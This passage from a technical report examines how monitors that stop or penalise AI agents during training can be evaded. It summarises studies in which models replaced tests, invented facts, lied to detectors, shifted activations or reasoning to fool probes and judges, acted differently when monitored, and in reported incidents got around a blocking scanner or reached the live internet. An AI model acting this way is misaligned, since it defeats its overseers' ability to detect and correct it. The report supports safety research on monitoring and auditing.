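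All of these experiments used simulated supervisors, which usually compared the agent's action with an expert policy's and stopped the agent if the difference in expected reward was too large. The researchers didn't test human supervisors, who may react inconsistently or change their standards as they watch. RIFT still worked when the supervisor missed stops at random, but this is a much easier problem than evasion because the agent can't make random misses more likely by changing its behaviour.

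Whether this approach helps against trigger evasion depends on what the prior already does. If the prior normally falls on its chest, the second term penalizes a new habit of falling on the forearms, though avoiding enough stops can still outweigh the penalty. If the prior already falls on its forearms, the trigger rarely fires and the second term helps preserve the habit. The designer should therefore measure the prior's unsafe events directly before using it as an anchor.

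## Stopping language-model agents during training when a monitor flags them

Language-model agents write text, run code and call other software, so the unsafe event is often one that a force sensor can't detect, such as cheating on a test or opening files without permission. The trigger is usually a monitor's score, and the monitor's mistakes can depend on wording and style.

### Four ways to respond to a flag

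When a monitor flags a rollout, the designer can stop it and give it no further reward, let it finish and subtract a penalty, screen it out, or pause it until a person has checked it.

Stopping or pausing an agent prevents whatever it would have done next, which matters if its tools reach real systems. Many language models train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that Çağatan and Zhao used on the gridworlds. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) points out that GRPO has no component for predicting future reward, so it can't treat a stopped rollout as a truncation. The designer has to choose a reward for the stopped rollout, and a reward of 0 acts as a hidden penalty.

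With screening, a flagged rollout has no effect on the reward part of the update. If a flagged rollout is paused instead, a reviewer still has to decide whether to resume it, score it as a failure or discard it. These reviews take a lot of time. A training run of 400 steps with 256 rollouts per step produces about 100,000 rollouts, so a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate could send reviewers about 5,000 harmless ones.

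### Eight attempts at one problem

GRPO computes each rollout's advantage by subtracting the average reward of its group from the rollout's own reward. Training makes the text of a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a programming problem and can cheat on the tests. Passing the tests earns 3 points, whether or not the agent cheats, and failing with code that runs earns 0.5. One attempt succeeds honestly, two fail and five cheat. The monitor flags three of the cheats, and the designer stops those with a reward of 0. The eight rewards total 10, so the mean is 1.25, and each unflagged cheat has an advantage of 3 − 1.25 = +1.75.

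| Response to the three flagged cheats | Group mean | Unflagged cheats and honest success | Failures | Flagged cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.375 | +0.625 | −1.875 | +0.625 |
| Stop at 0, or subtract 3 | 1.25 | +1.75 | −0.75 | −1.25 |
| Subtract 6 | 0.125 | +2.875 | +0.375 | −3.125 |
| Screen out | 2.0 | +1.0 | −1.5 | No update |

The honest success and the unflagged cheats earn the same reward, so they always have the same advantage. Stopping the flagged cheats lowers the average reward, which nearly triples the unflagged cheats' advantage. Screening also raises it, but only to +1.0.

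Stopping and penalties discourage flagged cheats, but they also give the learner a direct contrast between cheats the monitor catches and cheats it misses. Screening removes this contrast but doesn't discourage cheating, since an unflagged cheat still earns 2.5 points more than an honest failure.

With a penalty above 5 points, the group mean falls below 0.5 and the two failures get a positive advantage. The model then learns to fail in ways that the monitor doesn't flag, which is a form of task withdrawal. If the monitor flags all eight attempts and the designer stops them all with a score of 0, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing about cheating from that group.

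Many implementations also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The unflagged cheats then have an advantage of 0.58 without a monitor, 0.82 with screening, 1.28 with a stop and 1.10 with the penalty of 6. Stopping still favours them more than screening does, but doubling the penalty no longer adds to their advantage. With the penalty of 6, the failures still have a positive advantage of 0.14.

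Stopping a rollout partway through can also discourage harmless behaviour. The standard update gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so if an agent takes fifty harmless steps before the one that triggers the stop, the harmless steps become less likely too.

### Penalties in three flawed environments

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested penalties and screening with GRPO. They applied the monitor only after each rollout finished, so they did not measure the effect of stopping an agent midway. A penalty that cancels the reward for passing gives almost the same total reward as stopping the rollout with a reward of 0, so their penalty results are the closest evidence on stopping.

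The trained model was Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Each of the three training environments had a flaw in its reward, and no prompts or preliminary training encouraged the model to exploit it.

| Environment | Intended task | Flaw in the reward | What the model learned without a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Solve programming problems, for 3 points if the tests pass and 0.5 if the code compiles | A response can replace the function that runs the tests | To replace the tests |
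| Medical chat | Give the same answer as a physician, for 1 point | A wrong answer earns 0.5 if it agrees with the patient's suggestion | To agree with wrong suggestions |
| Biographies | Write a paragraph with many facts, a high share of true ones and good style | The number of facts counts double | To invent facts |

Each set-up ran with ten random seeds, for 400 training steps in the coding and medical environments and 200 in the biography one. Every step used 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each.

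Wong and colleagues used two kinds of monitor, a probe and a judge. The probe was a small classifier that read the model's internal activations, trained on examples of deception and similar behaviour from unrelated tasks. The judge was a separate language model, the much larger Qwen3 235B, that read the finished response. Its prompt described reward hacking in general terms, without mentioning the flaw. On coding responses collected beforehand, the probe caught 51% of hacks with a false-alarm rate of about 10%, and the judge caught 67% with a false-alarm rate of 3.5%.

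A coding run counted as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct responses, or if the share of correct responses dropped below half of the untrained model's. Without a monitor, every coding run on the standard problems met this definition. When the model lost 3 points for each flag, the same number it earned for passing the tests, most runs still did.

The penalties also limited what the model learned about programming. Wong and colleagues disabled the flaw and counted the problems each model solved. Models trained against the judge did slightly better than the untrained model but far worse than models trained in an environment without the flaw. Models trained against the probe did slightly worse than the untrained model.

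### Random errors and errors a model can exploit

Wong and colleagues tested whether the monitors' low recall was enough to explain the failures. They built simulated monitors from the true labels, flipping some at random to get an accuracy of 90%, 70% or 50%. The model can't exploit these errors because they are random.

The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved performance as well as or better than real monitors of the same or higher accuracy. So a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work as a penalty. A less accurate monitor can be safer than a more accurate one if the model can't learn where the less accurate monitor's errors are.

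Expected rewards explain the result for the 90% monitor. A hack earns 3.5 points but loses 3 points 90% of the time, for an average of 0.8. Around the point where hacking usually starts to rise quickly, an honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and averages more than a hack, about 1.25 points after losses from false alarms.

The same calculation for the 70% monitor gives 1.4 points for a hack and 0.65 for an honest attempt. The two break even at 82.5% accuracy, so the incentive still favours hacking at 70%. Yet this monitor matched or beat the real ones, which suggests that the real ones became much less effective once the model had adapted to them.

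### How the monitors lost accuracy

Wong and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can evade a probe. In semantic evasion, the model writes responses that the probe would have misjudged even before training. In representation evasion, the model's internal activations change, so the probe gives a lower score to text it would previously have flagged. To separate the two, they passed the same responses through the original model and compared the probe's scores. They call the difference representation drift, which is negative when the probe scores the trained model's activations lower than the original's.

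In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion appeared and hacking became common before representation evasion began. Someone who examined only the final model would see both kinds of evasion and might wrongly conclude that the change in activations had made hacking possible. That change was concentrated in the layer that the probe read and a nearby earlier one.

The second kind of evasion is more worrying, because it might also break other tools that read the model's activations. Wong and colleagues found that an ordinary reward penalty was enough to produce it, even though the model got information about the probe only through its effect on the reward. They contrast this with *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026), which found such shifts when training optimised against the probe directly.

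Judges also became less accurate. Wong and colleagues had a language model list recurring features of the responses, then checked which ones correlated with missed hacks. The judge was slightly more likely to miss a hack when a response had any of several presentation features unrelated to the code's honesty, and some of these features became much more common under the judge's penalty. Each correlation was weak, but 37 of 70 tests had a p-value below 0.05, where about 3.5 would be expected by chance. The p-values are only approximate because the rollouts within a run are not independent.

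This evasion partly carried over to judges that weren't used in training. In three runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge that supplied the penalty and by 30% to 34% for three other judges. A designer who keeps a second judge in reserve therefore can't assume that its errors are independent of the first one's. Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have stayed accurate.

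### How much pressure to apply

Wong and colleagues varied how much pressure the monitor put on training by changing the size of the penalty, the threshold for a flag, and how the score affected the reward. They measured this pressure as the average penalty early in training divided by the rest of the reward.

More pressure correlated with less hacking (−0.65), but also with somewhat more representation drift in runs with probes (−0.24, where negative drift indicates evasion). The correlation with drift is fairly weak, so it is of little use for predicting any single run. Small or infrequent penalties didn't prevent hacking at all, and the model learned to hack without first learning to evade.

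The strongest setting made the penalty proportional to the probe's score, up to twice the reward for passing. In 40% of those runs, the model stopped producing useful answers. The monitor penalised most of the responses to some prompts, many of them harmless. A few useless responses escaped the penalty and scored better than the rest, so GRPO reinforced them. The same effect appeared in the example of eight attempts, where a large penalty gave the failures a positive advantage. Overall, 12 of 670 training runs collapsed in this way.

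A run can also look successful while the monitor loses accuracy. In one run with a low threshold for flags, the model never learned to hack. The probe initially flagged about 60% of responses, all of them false alarms, and the flags became rarer as training continued. By the end the model had drifted by about −0.2. When Wong and colleagues tested the probe on a fixed set of hacks, its recall had fallen from 89% to 48%. Penalties for harmless responses had taught the model to produce activations that would also help hide real hacks.

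### Screening with a perfect monitor

Screening, which drops flagged rollouts, prevented representation drift in every coding run that used probes. But the models in those runs still hacked through semantic evasion, and screening gave no improvement with judges. Screening seems to remove the incentive for representation drift but not for semantic evasion.

Even when Wong and colleagues used the true labels to screen out every hack, four of ten runs still learned to hack. They counted a response as a hack only if it replaced the tests and also failed the real ones. Responses that replaced the tests but solved the problem stayed in the training data and earned full reward, so the model learned to replace tests. A penalty has an advantage here because it discourages the flagged behaviour, while screening only removes it from the training data.

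The failure came from where the label's definition drew the boundary, since the label was applied correctly. The designer should check whether behaviours just outside the definition make the harm more likely, and screen those that do. Lowering the threshold is a crude way to do this because it flags more harmless responses along with more borderline ones.

### Improvements that worked, and where they failed

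More capable judges worked better during training. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were about equally accurate on coding responses collected beforehand (85.2% and 85.7%), but models trained against GLM 5.1 solved more problems (19.4% versus 12.7%) and hacked less. Letting the judge reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse, so extra computation isn't a reliable substitute for a better judge.

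Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on hacks from three unmonitored runs in the same environment. When they repeated those runs with the same seeds and the new probe, there was no hacking or representation drift. On seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the drift was −0.32, at least as large as with the original probe. Training a probe on hacks from the run it will monitor would require doing each run twice, which would cost too much for most large models.

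Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. When the model's starting success rate was 49% instead of 20%, only 60% of unmonitored runs hacked, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training barely changed the results, so the easier problems did not just delay hacking. In terms of the break-even rule, easier problems raise the return of the safe policy. Giving partial credit for each test passed made no clear difference.

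Wong and colleagues then combined a lower threshold and easier problems with either a more capable judge or screening with the probe, and tested this combination in the other two environments.

| Environment and monitor | Before the improvements | Change in hacking rate with them, compared with no monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | No reduction in hacking | −22.4 percentage points |
| Medical chat, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
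| Biographies, probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

Both improved monitors for medical chat reduced hacking to the rate in an environment without the flaw. The judge caused no loss of performance, and the probe caused a small one. On earlier medical responses, the probe's new threshold caught 75% of hacks but also flagged 48% of harmless responses. Under screening, these false alarms shrink the training data instead of penalising the model, which is probably why the probe worked despite so many of them.

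The biography probe failed because its recall fell from 68% of hacks in the earlier data to about 30% of those that appeared as hacking became established. Easier data and screening made the result slightly worse. The improved judge suppressed hacking completely, but the reference text supported only 32% of the facts in the resulting biographies. That was better than the untrained model's 23% but well below the 49% from training without the flaw.

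No method in the study eliminated hacking without affecting performance across the environments. Wong and colleagues also used only one small model, with flaws they could detect by other means. Larger models might find subtler ways to evade a monitor, but larger judges might be harder to fool.

### Should a monitor affect the reward at all?

Some researchers would keep the monitor out of training and use it only to observe. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker and colleagues (2025), is the main early evidence for this view. They penalized a model during training whenever a monitor found a plan to hack in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. According to Cundy and Gleave, the chain of thought changed in a way that avoided triggering the monitor. Wong and colleagues say the penalty can obscure the reasoning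 without stopping the hacking, so the designer can lose a useful way to detect it.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* says that reinforcement learning teaches a reasoning model to treat the chain of thought as a private space where it won't face punishment. If models reveal their plans there because those plans go unpunished, penalising the plans removes the reason to reveal them. A penalty may not do the same damage if the monitor reads only the final answer or the agent's actions. However, Wong and colleagues cite other work in which monitors that saw only a model's outputs also led to obscured reasoning.

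If a monitor has no effect on reward, training can still reward the model for hacking. The designer then has to use what the monitor finds to repair the environment, which is slow if each repair reveals another flaw. But the designer knows that training didn't directly select for fooling the monitor.

Others argue that training against a monitor can work if the monitor is strong and the policy stays close to its starting point. According to Wong and colleagues, *The Obfuscation Atlas* shows that such training can produce either honesty or obfuscation aimed at the monitor. Cundy and Gleave studied which conditions favour each outcome.

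They built 65,000 examples in which a model answers a question about information it has received, each with a truthful and a deceptive response. They used a lie detector that reads the activations of the original model, Llama 3.1 8B, to help label pairs of responses, then trained a separate reward model on those pairs. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. With these rewards, a model that keeps lying in the same way earns less on average than an honest one if the detector catches more than a third of its lies.

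When the detector's recall was 57%, GRPO produced a model that lied in 93% of its responses. The model had learned to tell lies that the detector missed. When recall was 95%, only 8% of responses were lies. The share of lies rose abruptly as recall fell, exceeding 85% once recall was below about 75%.

The other condition was the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, similar to the penalty that kept the lunar lander close to its earlier policy. At a recall of about 70%, the rate of lying fell towards zero as this penalty grew. When its weight was below 0.05, around 90% of responses were undetected lies. At a recall of about 90%, the weight mattered much less. Wong and colleagues used a weight of only 0.001, which may help explain why they saw so much evasion, although the rewards and tasks differed too much for a direct comparison.

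Cundy and Gleave also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of paired responses instead of generating new ones during training. Models trained this way lied in fewer than 25% of responses at realistic levels of recall. This fits the earlier account of selection, since the model doesn't try out new lies during training. But DPO usually performs worse than methods like GRPO, and an agent can't easily learn long tasks without practice.

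The good results at high recall depend partly on the reward model being imperfect. Cundy and Gleave think it did not learn to reward the few undetected lies in its training data. When they used a more accurate reward model with GRPO, the model being trained generally learned to deceive more at the same recall. Their starting model was also already fairly honest, and they note that the strong penalty for moving away from it may be impractical when training the largest models.

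Newer evidence supports using a strong monitor in the reward. *HACKTRACE* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on coding problems and subtracted a detector's score from the reward. In extended training with a weight of 1 on the score, none of the passing responses in the measured period cheated, and 21.3% of attempts passed honestly. With a penalty based on the model's own reports of cheating, 50.9% of passing responses cheated and 12.5% of attempts passed honestly. But with a weight of 0.5, the detector penalty did worse than the self-report penalty, so even a good detector's score has to be weighted heavily enough.

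A simple text classifier based on word frequencies failed as a penalty. At first it ranked cheats above honest passes with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. By step 240 the score had fallen to 0.14, so the classifier usually rated honest responses as more suspicious than cheats, and cheating had returned to 46% of passing responses. The main detector in *HACKTRACE*, which played no part in that run, still flagged 96% of the cheats. A broader text-based classifier remained effective for the same 240 steps, with 1.2% cheating. The number of features a monitor uses may matter as much as whether it reads text or activations.

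Advocates of screening accept a weaker effect on the unwanted behaviour in return for less pressure on the monitor. Their best evidence is that representations did not drift in Wong's coding runs with probes, and that the screened medical probe succeeded. The strongest evidence against screening is that four runs hacked despite perfect labels.

These results conflict less than the positions do. Penalties worked when the monitor missed little, covered the behaviour broadly and carried enough weight, and failed when it was narrow or weak. A designer can measure recall in advance only on behaviour that already exists, and the biography probe shows that this measurement can quickly go out of date. For an unfamiliar harm, it therefore seems safer to start with a monitor that doesn't affect reward, or to screen with a low threshold, and to add penalties only after checking that recall stays high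 through training.

Designers can also separate the decision to stop an agent from the decision about its reward. A designer may have to stop an agent at once to protect an outside system, but can still exclude the stopped rollout from the update. The designer could also penalize a rollout only when a person confirms the event, which would spare harmless rollouts but still favour cheats that nobody flagged.

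### Pausing an agent in use

A monitor can also stop an agent after training, when no learner is updating the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a monitor for a model that works on its own for long periods. OpenAI had allowed limited internal use of the model, then withdrew access after seeing unwanted behaviour that its earlier evaluations had missed. In one case, the model worked around a scanner that had blocked it.

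OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. The model didn't always repeat its earlier actions, so the replays are only an approximate test of recall.

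Pausing a flagged session doesn't change the model by itself, but it becomes a training signal if developers later train on saved sessions and leave out the paused ones. Suppose, for example, that 100 sessions each contain one unsafe event, and that 90 of these events are ordinary and 10 are hard to see. If the monitor catches 90% of the ordinary events and 10% of the hard-to-see ones, 9 of each kind remain in the training data. The hard-to-see kind has then grown from a tenth of all unsafe events to half.

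Training the agent to imitate those sessions would still reduce unsafe events from 10% of sessions to about 2%. The monitor would also miss fewer unsafe events in total, so this is not yet trigger evasion. But the monitor's recall would fall from 82% to 50%. If the events it has trouble detecting help the agent finish its tasks, further training on task success could make them more common.

Repeated tuning can have a similar effect without any saved sessions. If developers repeatedly adjust the model and keep the version with the fewest pauses, they are selecting for a low rate of flags, even though no individual pause changes a reward. They would also favour evasion if they built evaluations from past incidents and used the same monitor to judge whether the model had passed.

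OpenAI built evaluations from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and adjusted the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions. None of this shows that OpenAI trained the model on pauses or selected models by how often they set off the monitor. Adjusting the monitor doesn't train the model, but a change that removes false alarms can also lower the monitor's recall. It is safer to measure recall on a fixed set of examples after every adjustment.

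### Monitors in OpenAI's training runs

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) also requires monitoring during training, for reinforcement learning with tools on the company's more capable models. Classifiers check the model's activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more compute. The most serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models. The company doesn't say what reward a flagged rollout receives.

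In late September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company recommends monitoring runs live with high recall and automatically pausing any affected run. It also recommends tuning the graders, the programs that assign reward, to penalise models for exploiting the training environment, without letting the graders see the chain of thought. OpenAI therefore combines two of the positions above by penalising misbehaviour that shows in a model's actions while trying to keep training pressure off its reasoning.

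OpenAI discovered that some graders had read the chain of thought during the training of recent models, and presented evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the outside group Redwood Research, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. The case suggests that a developer can train against a monitor by accident, but that a limited amount of such training need not ruin the monitor.

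Even if monitoring never affects reward, it can help contain an agent. Business Today's October article *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes an incident in which a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured system. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. A pause at that point limits the damage. What the model learns depends on how the developers treat the rollout afterwards.

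By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described checks on monitorability that the company runs during training and before release. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. These checks could reveal a gradual loss of recall like the one in Wong's run with no hacking, if the tests include unsafe behaviour and not just whatever the model happens to produce.

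Outside researchers may soon be able to examine the incentives too. Apollo Research is one of four groups that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. According to its plans, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert oversight, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. It is to have access to training data, flagged behaviours and records of interventions during training, which could show how OpenAI rewarded the rollouts that its monitors flagged.

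## Checking whether the agent avoids the harm or only the trigger

A falling trigger rate is good news only if the harm has fallen too. The designer can check this in seven steps, the first three of them before training:

1. Define the unsafe event without mentioning the trigger.
2. Measure the trigger's recall before training.
3. Set up an independent check, a measurement of the unsafe event that plays no part in training or in choosing between trained models.
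4. Audit a random sample of unflagged episodes throughout training.
5. Track the event rate, trigger rate, recall and task success together.
6. Repeat the training with several random seeds.
7. Test the trained agent with the trigger removed or altered.

### Before training

Someone who has never seen the trigger should be able to apply the definition of the harm. For the G1, "torso force above 1 newton" fails this test, while "a load on any part that would break it on the real robot" passes. The designer then has to turn the definition into something measurable, such as a peak force for each part, and decide in advance how to classify borderline cases.

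To measure recall, the designer labels a random sample of early episodes, including some where the trigger did not fire, and calculates the share of unsafe episodes that the trigger caught. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute when unsafe events are rare. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) tests a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million online comments, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly, compared with about 94% for a filter that removed nothing, but it caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

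A sample of early episodes covers only what the agent already does. The designer should also deliberately create unsafe episodes, for example by scripting the robot to fall onto its wrists, forearms, hips and back. These episodes show which unsafe events the trigger misses, and the recordings can be reused later as a fixed test set.

### A worked example

Suppose that early in training the designer labels all 1,000 episodes in a batch and finds 200 unsafe events, of which the trigger flagged 180. Later, the trigger flags 20 episodes out of 1,000, all correctly. The designer audits a random 200 of the 980 unflagged episodes and finds that 30 are unsafe. This 15% rate implies about 147 missed events among the 980, and about 167 unsafe events in total.

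| | Early batch | Later batch |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes correctly flagged | 180 | 20 |
| Missed events | 20 | about 147 |
| All unsafe events | 200 | about 167 |
| Recall | 90% | about 12% |

Flags fell by 89%, but harm fell by only about 16%. The clearest sign of trouble is that missed events increased sevenfold. The same audit of the early batch would have found about 5 unsafe episodes instead of 30.

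The estimate of 167 is rough. A standard 95% confidence interval puts the unsafe share of unflagged episodes between 10.7% and 20.6%, or 105 to 202 missed events. That gives 125 to 222 unsafe events in the whole batch, so the audit doesn't establish that harm fell. Recall did fall sharply, since it is only 16% even at the lowest total in that range. Labelling the remaining 780 episodes would show how many unsafe events the batch contained.

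An audit that finds nothing also leaves some uncertainty. If $n$ audits turn up no unsafe events, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends this rule for trials in which no harm appeared. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact limit, which at 95% confidence is

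$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 200 audits, this is 1.5%, or just under 15 missed events among the 980 episodes. With 20 correct flags, recall could then be as low as 58%. To show that recall was still about 90%, the designer would have to audit around 620 of the 980 and find no missed events.

Reporting an estimate without an interval can also reward evaluators for using small samples. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied the same problem in searches of large document collections, where lawyers need to know how many relevant documents a search has missed. In his example, the search had found 25% of the relevant documents, but estimates from samples of 100 found and 100 unfound documents averaged 31%. About one sample in twenty would have contained no missed relevant documents, giving an estimate of 100%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own searches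 therefore have an incentive to sample less. He also found that the usual bell-curve interval is often wrong when events are rare, and recommends one based on the beta-binomial distribution, which accounts for the sizes of both the sample and the collection.

The designer can run a smaller audit on every batch and a larger one only after an alert. Suppose the smaller audit checks 50 unflagged episodes and raises an alert if 5 or more are unsafe. An alert would occur in fewer than 1% of batches at the early miss rate and in 89% at the later rate.

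### Searching where cheating is likely

Some developers also search for suspicious episodes. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits during the training of a tool-using agent. The audits ran every one to three days on 10,000 to 100,000 sessions across 147 environments. The auditors looked for signatures such as attempts to read the grader's files, and for large clusters of sessions with identical scores, which usually meant that a constant answer earned credit. For the three best sessions in each environment, they rebuilt the graded work and checked what it actually did. They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it.

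High-scoring sessions are a sensible place to look for exploits, because an exploit has to score well for training to reinforce it. But a targeted search can't show how common exploits are, since nobody knows how many it missed. The same caution applies to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training two language models. The logged share of confirmed reward hacks stayed below 2% throughout, but that figure can't include undetected hacks, and training gave confirmed hacks a reward of zero, which put pressure on the models to avoid confirmation. A random audit of the cases not confirmed as hacks would show whether the true share was close to 2%.

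### Reading the measurements together

No single measurement identifies what the agent has learned, but the combination usually does.

| What happened | Trigger rate | Unsafe events in the independent check | Missed events | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real avoidance | Falls | Fall | Level or falling | Holds or rises |
| Trigger evasion | Falls | Stay high, or fall much less than flags | Rise | Usually holds or rises |
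| Task withdrawal | Falls | Fall | Fall | Falls |
| Broken monitor | Drops suddenly, or is near zero from the start | Unrelated to the trigger rate | High from the moment it broke | May do anything |

The monitor's recall usually falls both when the agent learns to evade it and when the monitor breaks. The fixed test set of recorded events helps to distinguish these cases. If the monitor still catches those events, it works, and the agent has moved to behaviour the monitor can't detect. If it misses events it used to catch, the monitor or its connection to training has probably changed.

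A probe takes as input the activations of a model that changes during training, so the designer should also pass the same recordings through the original model, as Wong and colleagues did. If the probe works on the original model's activations but fails on the trained model's, training has changed the activations.

Real cases can mix these patterns. In the worked example, the agent may have learned to avoid some unsafe events while hiding others, and a fall in task success would suggest that it had also partly withdrawn from the task. Evaluators also need a measure of task success that the agent can't exploit, since a coding agent that cheats on its tests will appear to succeed more often.

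### Near-zero readings with very different behaviour

Zhou and Tao ran the most direct test of whether a low monitor reading means good behaviour. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), they trained Llama 3.1 8B on short programming problems, with a reward that depended on passing one test the model could see. The model could cheat by writing a program that just returned the expected answer. As an independent check, each problem also had two hidden tests that did not affect the reward. A program that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one counted as a hack.

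The experiment used three monitors as penalties. One was a probe on the model's activations. The other two measured how early the model commits to its final answer. They cut its reasoning short, had it answer from there, and compared that answer with its final one. A model that copies its answer from the test has it immediately, so early commitment suggests cheating. One of these two monitors combined five cutting points, and the other used a single cut a quarter of the way through the reasoning.

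All three monitors had passed the same offline test on 256 recorded responses, half of them hacks. They scored 0.775, 0.751 and 0.732, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A language-model judge scored 0.505 and was not used further. Zhou and Tao then trained three runs against each monitor, changing only the random seed, and tested 128 responses from the end of each run.

| Monitor | Hacking, seed 0 | Hacking, seed 1 | Hacking, seed 2 | Score |
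|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 95.3% | 96.9% | 96.1% | About zero throughout training |
| Five cuts | 15.6% | 93.8% | 88.3% | Median of zero in every run |
| Single cut | 93.0% | 13.3% | 9.4% | Median of zero in every run |

A single run without a monitor reached 98.4%. Someone who saw only the last column would have concluded that all nine monitored runs had gone well. The averages were also misleading. With the single cut, choosing the run with the lowest mean score (0.020) would have selected the worst one, which hacked in 93% of responses. The two runs that hacked much less had mean scores of 0.127 and 0.154.

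The probe failed because the training code read the model's activations at a different position from the offline test. The offline test read them at the end of the program, but the training code first added a short exchange asking the model whether it had answered truthfully, then read them after that. From the first recorded step, the score at this later position was about one billionth, whatever the model did. The runs were therefore close to having no monitor, and they provide little evidence about whether a working probe would have helped. Passing a few known hacks through the training code would have exposed the mistake before the first update.

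The two commitment monitors did respond to behaviour. In the runs where the model mostly hacked, its reasoning no longer showed early commitment, but its final programs still cheated. The low score was easy to reach partly because the penalty compared each response with others to the same problem, so it always pushed towards later commitment without setting a level that counted as good. Zhou and Tao acknowledge this, and say their finding is that runs with little hacking and runs with almost only hacking ended with the same median.

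This is a small study of one model in one programming environment. Its settings did little to limit how far the model could move from its starting point, and earlier work had found hacking and evasion common under those settings. Three seeds are enough to show that both outcomes can happen with the same readout, but not how often each happens or whether one monitor is better than another. In the runs with less hacking, the model still hacked in 9% to 16% of responses, and it might have hacked more with further training. Zhou and Tao also didn't keep the raw commitment scores from during training, so we can't tell whether the scores fell before or after the hacking spread.

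### Several seeds, and a changed trigger

The results also show why one run isn't enough. With the five-cut monitor, the hacking rate was 15.6% for seed 0 and 93.8% for seed 1. The average over the three runs is 66%, which isn't close to the rate in any of them, so it is better to report every seed separately.

If evasion appears in one run out of five, three seeds have a 51% chance of missing it, and ten seeds have an 11% chance. The rule for audits also applies to runs, so ten runs without evasion are consistent with a true frequency of up to 26%, and three with up to 63%. Ten seeds may be practical for a simulated robot, but a developer training a very large model may get only one run and have to rely more heavily on auditing it.

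After training, the designer should freeze the policy, so that it can't learn from the test, and then change the trigger. Removing the trigger lets each episode continue past the point where training would have stopped it, which can reveal harm that the early ending hid. Changing the threshold shows how close to the limit the agent operates. If lowering a robot's tilt limit from 1.0 to 0.9 radians raises the share of flagged episodes from 2% to 15%, the robot must often have been tilting to just under the old limit. Small errors in the threshold then matter a great deal, even though tilting that far isn't harm in itself.

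These tests matter most for an agent that can tell whether a monitor is present. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a purpose-built language model only on monitored episodes widened the gap between its monitored and unmonitored compliance from 1–18% to 43–95%. A control model mostly showed no such effect. A designer testing such an agent without its monitor should use a sandbox where something else can still stop it.

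### What makes a check independent

Keeping the check out of the reward is necessary, but the check can still fail in the same situations as the trigger. Suppose each misses 20% of unsafe events. If their errors are unrelated, together they miss only 4%, but if they miss the same events, the total stays at 20% and the check adds nothing. The check's usefulness therefore depends on its recall on the events that the trigger misses, which the designer can estimate from the unsafe episodes made on purpose.

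A second monitor of the same type is a weak check. The evasion that Wong and colleagues observed partly carried over to judges not used in training, and they recommend evaluating judges on whether their errors are unrelated as well as on accuracy. A check with a different physical or causal basis is safer. If the trigger reads force on the torso, the check could compute the load on every joint. In a simulator, such a check can cover every episode with almost no extra effort, as the hidden performance scores do in the gridworlds.

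For code, running the program is usually better than asking a model to judge it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) confirms suspected exploits in a widely used set of software-repair tasks by executing them. It also cites a study in which a language-model judge detected malicious repairs with only 55.4% accuracy. But tests cover only some inputs. In Zhou and Tao's experiment, a program could have passed the hidden tests by hard-coding more answers, without solving the problem in general.

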